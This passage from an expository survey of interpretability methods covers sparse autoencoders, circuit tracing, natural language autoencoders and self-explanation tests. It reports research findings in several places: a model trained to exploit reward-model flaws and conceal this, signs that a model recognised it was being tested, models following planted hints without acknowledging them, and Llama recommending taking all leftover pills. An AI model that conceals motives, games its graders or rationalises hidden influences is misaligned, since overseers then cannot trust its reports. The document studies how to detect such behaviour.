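LACOAT places each activation in a single cluster, although a review may praise the acting and criticise the plot at the same time. A sparse autoencoder instead represents an activation as a sum of several features. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

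Here *h* is the original activation, *z* lists how active each feature is, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Training pushes $\hat h$ towards *h* while allowing only a few non-zero entries in *z*. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted this method to classifiers and called the result ClassifSAE. They train the autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the target model's labels from a subset of the features, which concentrates the features that matter for the task in that subset. A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than about 10% of the texts. They extracted 20 concepts for each of seven target models, the largest an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on four datasets of news, film reviews and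 tweets.

They first replaced the activations with their reconstructions and counted how often the label stayed the same. Llama's label stayed the same in 96% of cases, so the 20 concepts contain most of what the model needs to choose a label. They then set one concept to zero at a time and counted how often the label changed. The main results include only texts in which the concept was active, because averaging over all texts would make a rare but important concept look trivial. For example, if a concept is active in 5% of texts and removing it changes the label in 40% of those, the label changes in only 2% of all texts.

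To measure how coherent a concept is, they used a separate language model to compare the texts that activate it. A coherence of zero means that these texts are no more alike than an average pair from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of labels changed, followed by the coherence, for ClassifSAE, an ordinary sparse autoencoder and HI-Concept, a method whose training directly rewards concepts that affect the prediction:

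| Method | BERT | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Llama (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 29.7 / 0.18 | 26.2 / 0.06 | 7.3 / 0.10 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2.0 / 0.31 | 9.0 / 0.15 | 16.0 / 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9 / 0.45 | 12.0 / 0.47 | 17.6 / 0.37 |

Le Bail and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how much a concept affects the decision and how easily people can interpret it. The results for BERT and GPT-J fit this conclusion. On Llama, ClassifSAE did better than HI-Concept on both measures, so the trade-off may not hold for every model. HI-Concept's features were active in 39% to 62% of the texts, and features that broad may represent little more than the label itself.

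The coherence score measures how similar the texts behind a concept are, but it doesn't test the concept's name either. A person still has to decide whether the texts share a topic, a tone or a style of headline. SAEfarer, the tool presented in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), lets users check a name themselves. It shows how a feature's activity relates to the predicted probabilities and to the classifier's errors, and users can type in a text to see whether it activates the feature. This can quickly expose a bad name, but it doesn't show whether the feature affects the model's decision, because a feature can be active whenever the model predicts "sports" without influencing that prediction.

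### Naming groups of neurons

Sparse autoencoders usually describe one layer, but a decision passes through dozens. Circuit tracing follows it through the whole model, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated both the tracing and the naming for Llama 3.1 8B. Their units are neurons, which are single numbers computed in the feed-forward steps. They score each neuron by multiplying its value *m* by a gradient:

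$$\alpha=m\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{target}}{\partial m}$$

where the target is the sum of the model's five highest logits. The product estimates how much the neuron contributed, and the program keeps neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of the target.

For each remaining neuron, the program works out which input tokens affect it and which output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model describes the inputs that activate each group, and another describes the group's effect on the output. Simulators predict the numerical scores from these descriptions, and the program keeps the description that gives the best predictions. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the results into a short label.

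Arora and colleagues compared a language model's descriptions of eight groups of neurons involved in the Dallas question with a human expert's. Scores predicted from the language model's descriptions of inputs had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true scores, compared with 0.78 for the expert's. For descriptions of effects on the output, the average correlations were 0.81 for the language model and 0.65 for the expert. The language model had an advantage because the researchers used the best of its 20 attempts, chosen using the same simulator that did the scoring.

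They also tested the labels by switching groups off. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", that probability fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%, presumably as the start of "Oklahoma City". Without a group whose label refers to the first token of a capital city, the model answered "Texas" instead. These effects fit the labels well, but this is a favourable case because researchers had already studied the question in detail by hand.

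The labels did less well on a practical problem. In a prompt from an earlier study that two of the same researchers had worked on, a hurried user mentions five leftover pills. Llama sometimes recommends taking all of them. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They switched groups off or doubled their activity, and collected 50 answers for each change. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

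| Label of the group | Correlation with harmful answers across variants | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 0.24 | 56% | 38% |

Switching off the group labelled "pills safety redirect" made harmful answers far more common, as its label would suggest. Two other groups had the opposite effect from what their labels would suggest. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled their rate. Arora and colleagues suspect that the group labelled "urgent medication reminders" has more to do with following instructions in general.

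For three of the five groups, the correlation and the effect of switching the group off point in opposite directions. A summary such as "the model's medication safety features protected the user" would match the label and the correlation but be wrong about what the group does. The automatic scoring didn't prevent this because it checks whether a description predicts attribution scores, which only estimate the effect of changing the neurons.

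### Testing the names

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, similarly criticize earlier work for often naming features from the texts that activate them without testing the names by intervention. They grouped and labelled features by fixed rules, according to how the features responded to a small set of prompts about specific concepts. They then ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, swapping one entity for another. The labelled groups did better than both random groups and groups with a similar overall influence on the output. The second comparison is much more demanding than LACOAT's random vectors because it rules out the possibility that any influential group would have done as well.

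Other systems build labels from existing labels. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give a language model only the descriptions of individual features and ask it to sort them into groups. It produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, on 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The groups help researchers find a step they expect. But the language model could be drawing on its own training data, which places Dallas in Texas, and it cannot detect when a feature's description is wrong.

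A narrative can also misstate a correct analysis. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a system in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B explains traced circuits to non-specialists. A program checks the claims in each explanation against the underlying data, and it confirmed 45 of the 46 claims in the circuit overviews. This check catches errors like GPT-3.5's change of "good premise" to "bad premise". It can't catch mistakes in the data itself, so the researchers separately removed the traced components and compared the effect with that of removing random ones.

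Another approach is to build the concepts into the model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits the activation before the output layer into a sum:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

where $\hat k$ comes from known concepts, $\hat u$ from concepts without names, and ε is whatever is left over. Each concept's contribution to an output can then be calculated directly, much like the filters' contributions in the bird classifier. A summary based on this calculation could still leave out a good deal if the unnamed concepts or the remainder contributed a large share, and the names of the known concepts would still need testing.

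Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAEVerbalizer* that names inferred from a feature's observed behaviour are superficial. They insert the feature's direction into a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to describe it in words, instead of collecting texts that activate the feature. The trained model can also describe features outside its training data.

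## Translating an activation into text and back

Each name for a feature or group of neurons covers a small part of an activation, so a description built from these names leaves out whatever has no name. Another approach is to train a language model to describe a whole activation in prose. It is hard to decide which descriptions to reward, because nobody has a list of what an activation contains.

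### Activation oracles

Some researchers avoid this difficulty by using activations whose contents they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training data by Pan and colleagues. A user tells a chatbot to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The researchers take activations from the conversation and train a second model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about them, such as how the assistant engages the user. They know the right answer because they know the instruction.

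Researchers can ask an oracle about exactly what interests them, but it is trained only on questions that somebody could answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may answer yes just because that sounds plausible.

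### The round trip

Researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, in May 2026. In an NLA, one model turns an activation into text and a second model turns the text back into an activation. The researchers then measure how close the result is to the original, so the method needs no questions or known answers. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

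Both models start as copies of the target model. The researchers take an activation *h* from one layer ℓ, usually about two-thirds of the way through the target model, and rescale it to length one. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the activation, suitably scaled, replaces the vector the model would normally look up for that token. The verbaliser then writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.

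The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to ℓ. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned map then multiplies its activation at the final token by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

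To make this error easier to interpret, the researchers convert it to the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

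### Training the two models

A plain copy of the target model has not been trained to take an activation in place of a word, so it responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, and record the target model's activation at the last token of each cut text. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

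Claude Opus 4.5 is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that the summaries introduce unknown biases. The way the verbaliser describes things, including how it discusses what a model expects, comes from this stage.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each of them into an activation. The reward for a description is the negative of its error:

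$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. If two descriptions of the same activation have errors of 0.10 and 0.30, training makes the verbaliser more likely to write texts like the first and less likely to write texts like the second. In the same step, the reconstructor adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the original activations. For the Claude models, the researchers used a logarithm of the error in the reward, which doesn't change which of two descriptions wins.

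Nothing in this reward requires readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when the verbaliser moves away from its earlier style, so that it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(h,z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{AV}\,\|\,\text{AV}_{\text{start}}\big)$$

AV is the verbaliser, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty compares the verbaliser's current probabilities for the next token with those it had after the warm start. The constant β sets the penalty's strength. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set β to 0.01 for NLAs they trained on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

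After training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

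They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code in which words carried hidden meanings. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

An earlier study found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the rhyme with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

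To find out whether this state affected the rhyme, they edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

$$\Delta=\text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

Taking the difference should cancel much of the error that the two reconstructions have in common. They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break:

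$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other lines came out garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter version of the test replaces the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description, instead of adding a difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. The choice of layer may explain the different results, but the failure on Opus 4.6 also means that the text didn't capture enough of the model's state to replace it.

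The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, but without the formula it always gave an odd one. The researchers edited the descriptions of one token in the system prompt so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Steering with the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector.

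This edit changes the reward without naming the answer, which makes it better evidence than the rhyme. The random vector is a weak comparison, though, as it was in LACOAT's ablation test. A better comparison would be a vector made by changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description of unrelated text, which would show whether any mention of a penalty makes the model more obedient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt and that they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

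### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker writing in English. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

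They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the language of the reply appeared in the descriptions long before the model used it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language, so that the model learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. They searched the data and found such examples.

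The descriptions indicated a state, and the researchers inferred that faulty training data might have produced it, though the descriptions didn't mention such data. Finding the data makes the researchers' account much more likely, but the conclusive test would be to retrain the model without those examples.

It is less clear that the researchers needed the NLA. *Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen and colleagues, gave two older Claude models a short description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 put the faulty translations among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The description left out the cause, but the people who wrote it knew the answer, which may have influenced their wording. However, a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right, and the early references to Russian gave the researchers a reason to check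 the translations first.

### Invented details

The description that the researchers edited in the rhyme experiment also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, although the prompt contained nothing like it. Anthropic uses this example in its announcement to warn that the explanations can be wrong, and advises reading them for themes rather than single claims.

To study such confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims about the text and judged whether each was true. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle from the right period that the passage did not mention.

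A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the descriptions are not independent. Neighbouring activations reflect almost the same text, and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it can repeat the same mistake across several tokens.

In another test, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training, although we might expect training to gradually remove claims that contribute less to reconstruction.

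All these checks compare a description with the text the model read. A claim that the model "plans to mislead the grader" can't be checked this way, and the error rate for such claims is unknown.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem goes deeper than occasional inventions, because a successful reconstruction is the wrong kind of evidence for an explanation. Their argument runs as follows:

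1. An explanation of an internal state is faithful if the role it gives the state is the role that the state actually plays in producing the output.
2. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
3. To rebuild an activation, a description has to pick out which state it is, but it doesn't have to explain what the state does.
4. A claim about what the state does therefore affects the score only through where its wording moves the reconstruction, and a false claim can move it to the same place as a true one.
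5. So a high score does not show that the claims about the state's role are true.

They illustrate this with a two-part description. The first part says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part doesn't increase the reconstruction error. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would increase the error only to the extent that the new words interfere with the reconstruction.

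Similarly, a verbaliser might describe the activation at the end of the film review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" as "a review that concedes a weak plot and praises the acting; the model is weighing the two". The part about the review could lead to an excellent reconstruction even though the part about weighing would be false of the invented classifier, which based its decision on whatever followed the "but".

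An activation's effect on the output depends on the layers after ℓ. The reconstructor doesn't have those layers, and the target model computes *h* before reaching them. If someone replaced the weights in all the later layers with random numbers, the target model would produce gibberish, but the same description of the same activation would get the same score. The verbaliser does have copies of the later layers and might have learned something from them about how the model uses its activations, but the reward doesn't check whether it reports this correctly.

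Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to rebuild Qwen3-8B's activations without a verbaliser's description, using only the last 12 tokens of the input, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA whose verbaliser could read activations at 12 positions reached about 0.8. That verbaliser had also begun to copy the input. Its descriptions contained 11.2 consecutive input tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Copied input is enough to reconstruct an activation quite well, but it doesn't explain anything about the model.

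NLAs are much better at identifying what an activation contains. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using arithmetic on activations in four open models. For "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan", for example, they added the activations for "France" and "Tokyo" and subtracted the one for "Paris". The verbaliser had never seen such a combination in training, but its descriptions named the fourth word, here "Japan", 80% to 87% of the time. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In analogies where the third word alone never led the verbaliser to the answer, 77% to 82% of the descriptions still named the fourth word. So the text does follow the contents of the activation, which reconstruction requires according to the third premise.

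The argument doesn't imply that most claims about a state's role are false. A true account may often use words that also help the reconstruction. The deletion test comes closest to measuring this, but Šekrst and Geld point out that every claim it deleted was about the input text. They also think the test's results fit their view better than the alternative. If the score measured truth, a false claim should lower a description's score whether or not it was close to the subject, but related false claims helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones.

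### What the edits and other checks establish

Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" or "rewarded" to "penalised" changed what the model wrote, which could be taken to show that the descriptive words are connected to what the states do. Šekrst and Geld accept the results but deny that they support the reconstruction score. In their view, the new word led the reconstructor to produce an activation in a different region of the space. The researchers learned what that state does by steering the model and watching its output. A word that led to the same region but described it wrongly would have scored just as high.

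This answer seems right, and the NLA is still useful because it can help researchers choose which state to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld are more cautious. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have reacted as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state could then be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

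As a solution, Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report the claims that identify a state separately from the claims about what it does. A program would then edit a claim about what the state does and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim counts as unverified. If it does, the program steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks the result. A successful check would show that the edited content can influence the model, but by their own reasoning about rewards, it wouldn't show that the original state had the role described.

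Other checks don't use the reconstructor. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that. A separate analysis traced the model's internal features and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the tool had returned anything and outweighed the tool's result. This analysis independently supports a claim about the model's process, which is the kind of evidence that Šekrst and Geld ask for.

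The evidence is harder to interpret when the claim is about what a model believes. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The NLA's measurements generally moved in the expected direction when the researchers compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that the measurements would move in the same way if the model's internal state represented only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark.

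The steering results are harder to attribute to format, because the vectors came from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a similar one that didn't. But steering adds the topic of testing to the activations. If the descriptions then mention testing, that shows that the verbaliser can detect the topic, not that the unsteered model believed it was in a test.

In an auditing game, where the correct answer was known, researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor with an NLA and no access to the training data found this motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had the motive in its own weights and may have described it from there instead of reading it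 in a particular activation. This is a problem if the description is supposed to explain a single decision, but not if the auditor only wants to find the motive. Šekrst and Geld add that a model in ordinary use has no planted answer to check against, so the advice to verify every description is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most.

### Did a hint cause the wrong answer?

Bazzani and Mossing devised a test that a description can pass only if it contains information about the cause of a decision. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square from that question and asked it again. The square had influenced Qwen if it then answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. They used 438 cases of each kind,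 matched for difficulty, and kept only those where at least four out of five attempts agreed.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 other descriptions labeled with the right answers, and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced Qwen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set of questions, but they asked whether the square marked correct options, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked what the model would have done without the square, which is much closer to the claim in a summary of a decision.

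Scores on this test improved only during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions. These changes improved scores on several other tests but not on this one.

### Rewarding true claims

Their most direct attempt to reduce confabulation was to reward accuracy. A judge, again Opus 4.8, compared each description with the text before the activation and with four continuations that the model might have written. It gave a score *s* from 1 to 9, which they added to the reward:

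$$r'=r+0.0213\cdot\frac{s-5}{4}$$

A perfect score therefore adds 0.0213 to the reward, and the worst score subtracts the same amount. This is small, but it accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

Using this reward throughout training reduced the verbaliser's false claims, mainly by making its descriptions vaguer. One text announced an event held by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the extra reward described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting". This is true but leaves out most of what a reader would want to know, as does the summary that a classifier "responded to the opinions in the review".

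Bazzani and Mossing then applied the reward only in the last 50 rounds. Accuracy improved substantially, and a judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The only clear drawback was that the verbaliser became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

Under the judge's instructions, claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward, because the judge can't check them. The training therefore makes an NLA more reliable about the text but doesn't further constrain its claims about what the model is doing with the text. It could even make those claims more misleading, since readers will probably trust a description more when its other details are right.

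### Better reconstruction, worse descriptions

If reconstruction is a good measure of how informative a description is, the two should improve together. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the results of 12 training runs and found that all their test scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but two of the test scores fell.

One of these declines came from a test with old books, where a judge had to work out from the descriptions when a passage was written. The other came from a test where Qwen answered math problems without writing out any steps, and the judge looked for a plausible method in the description. The second decline is less worrying than it sounds, because a plausible method isn't necessarily the one the model used.

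Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser gradually replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor. In their tests, though, more training continued to make it better at revealing a secret word that researchers had trained a model to hide, and at naming injected concepts. More training made no difference on the hint test. They think this may be because the activations contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances, and they cite the study by Karvonen and colleagues in support.

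### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help someone predict how a model will respond to a changed prompt. Three of the four researchers had also worked on NLAs. They collected unusual responses to mostly real user prompts, then used an automated investigator to edit the prompts and find out what caused each response.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

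The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by no more than 15. A language model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

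| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. More descriptions and more consultations didn't help either. The results were the same when Qwen3-8B was the target model.

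The tools influenced the predictors' verdicts. The NLA changed Opus 4.8's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

This is consistent with the early improvement on the hint test, where the judge saw only descriptions and any information in them could raise its score. In this study, the predictor had already read the conversation, so a description could help only by adding something to it. The causes were also all features of the prompt, which the predictor could see. An NLA might do better when the important state leaves no trace in the text, as with a secret motive. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but they regard failure on cases that researchers can check as a bad sign for cases they can't.

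They also searched the NLA's descriptions for statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, they found such a statement for only three. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but the predictor had to infer the connection. Šekrst and Geld worry about false claims that a state plays a certain role, but the descriptions in this sample rarely made such claims, true or false.

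In one error, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default settings of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions referred to examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen the channel because it was famous, and predicted that changing the default setting would make no difference. When the investigator changed the setting, Gemma stopped using the name.

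## The model's own account of its decision

A user can get a self-explanation by asking the model why it gave an answer, such as why it labelled a review positive, and the model writes a sentence or two. Unlike tools that read activations, this doesn't require access to the model's internals. It takes almost no effort and works for any task, but the same network produces both the answer and the explanation.

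Some developers train a model on both labels and written explanations so that it learns to produce both. The explanations such a model writes depend heavily on what the explanations in its training data describe. Chatbot users more often ask for a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after it has answered. Many models also write a chain of thought before they answer, which can influence the answer but may omit other influences on it.

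### Learning to explain from people's explanations

Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, built a classifier that rates a product review and writes three short comments, one positive, one negative and one neutral. They trained it on data from PCMag, a website about electronics where each review has a rating and comments of this kind.

One network turns the review into a vector. From that vector, a second network predicts the rating and a third writes the comments. The comments play no part in the rating, so the two could easily disagree. To bring them closer together, Liu and colleagues trained another classifier to predict the rating from comments alone, and used it to compute a penalty:

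$$\text{EF}=|p_{\text{generated}}-p_{\text{human}}|+|p_{\text{generated}}-p_{\text{review}}|$$

Each *p* is the probability of the correct rating. The extra classifier produces the first two, one from the generated comments and one from the human comments. The third comes from the system's prediction based on the review. If they are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The second term connects the comments to the decision only through the rating. If the system gives a laptop 4.5 because of its brand name but then praises its screen, this term is still zero as long as the praise also suggests a 4.5.

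The penalty raised the accuracy of the ratings from 42.6% to 43.7%, which means about 15 more of the 1,356 test reviews were rated correctly. It also brought the comments closer to the human ones. Judges preferred the comments written with the penalty in 51% of cases and those written without it in 42%. The comments were sometimes incoherent. For one television, the system listed "Good black levels" as a strength and "Mediocre black levels" as a weakness.

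In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained the language model T5 to explain its answers, without using a special architecture. Given "explain sentiment:" followed by a film review, the model might output "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the model's explanations got a BLEU score of 33.7 against human-written references, while people's explanations scored 22.5 against each other. Raters thought that 90% of the model's explanations supported its label, compared with 78% of the references.

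Narang and colleagues think the model learned quirks of the reference explanations, and they don't conclude that it explains better than people. Some of the reference explanations for commonsense questions were nonsense. For example, a question whose answer was "cooties" came with the explanation "american horror comedy film directed".

The model also got a higher BLEU score than the best earlier system when trained on only 100 explanations of sentence pairs. When the training explanations covered only one set of film reviews, raters approved of 94% of its explanations for a different set. A hundred examples may be enough to teach a model what explanations look like, but people wrote these examples by looking at the sentences and the correct labels, so the examples contained nothing about the model.

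A match with human explanations therefore measures plausibility. The references are the same whichever model is tested, so two classifiers that give the same labels and write the same texts get the same score, even if one relies on the acting and the other on the word "but". A human reference for the invented film review would probably mention the superb acting and the thin plot, so the false story about weighing them would match it better than the true summary about the clause after "but". Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their model could make up an explanation that sounds reasonable.

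### Planting a hint

Researchers need to know at least one real driver of a decision to catch an explanation that leaves something out. In a hint test, they add the driver themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by biasing models towards particular answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the models generally rationalised their answers instead of mentioning the bias. Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to chains of thought in 2025 and also found models that followed a hint without mentioning it.

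*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version. The researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly, then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They use open-ended questions, because a model could hit on the hinted answer to a multiple-choice question by chance. Another language model then judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence:

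$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

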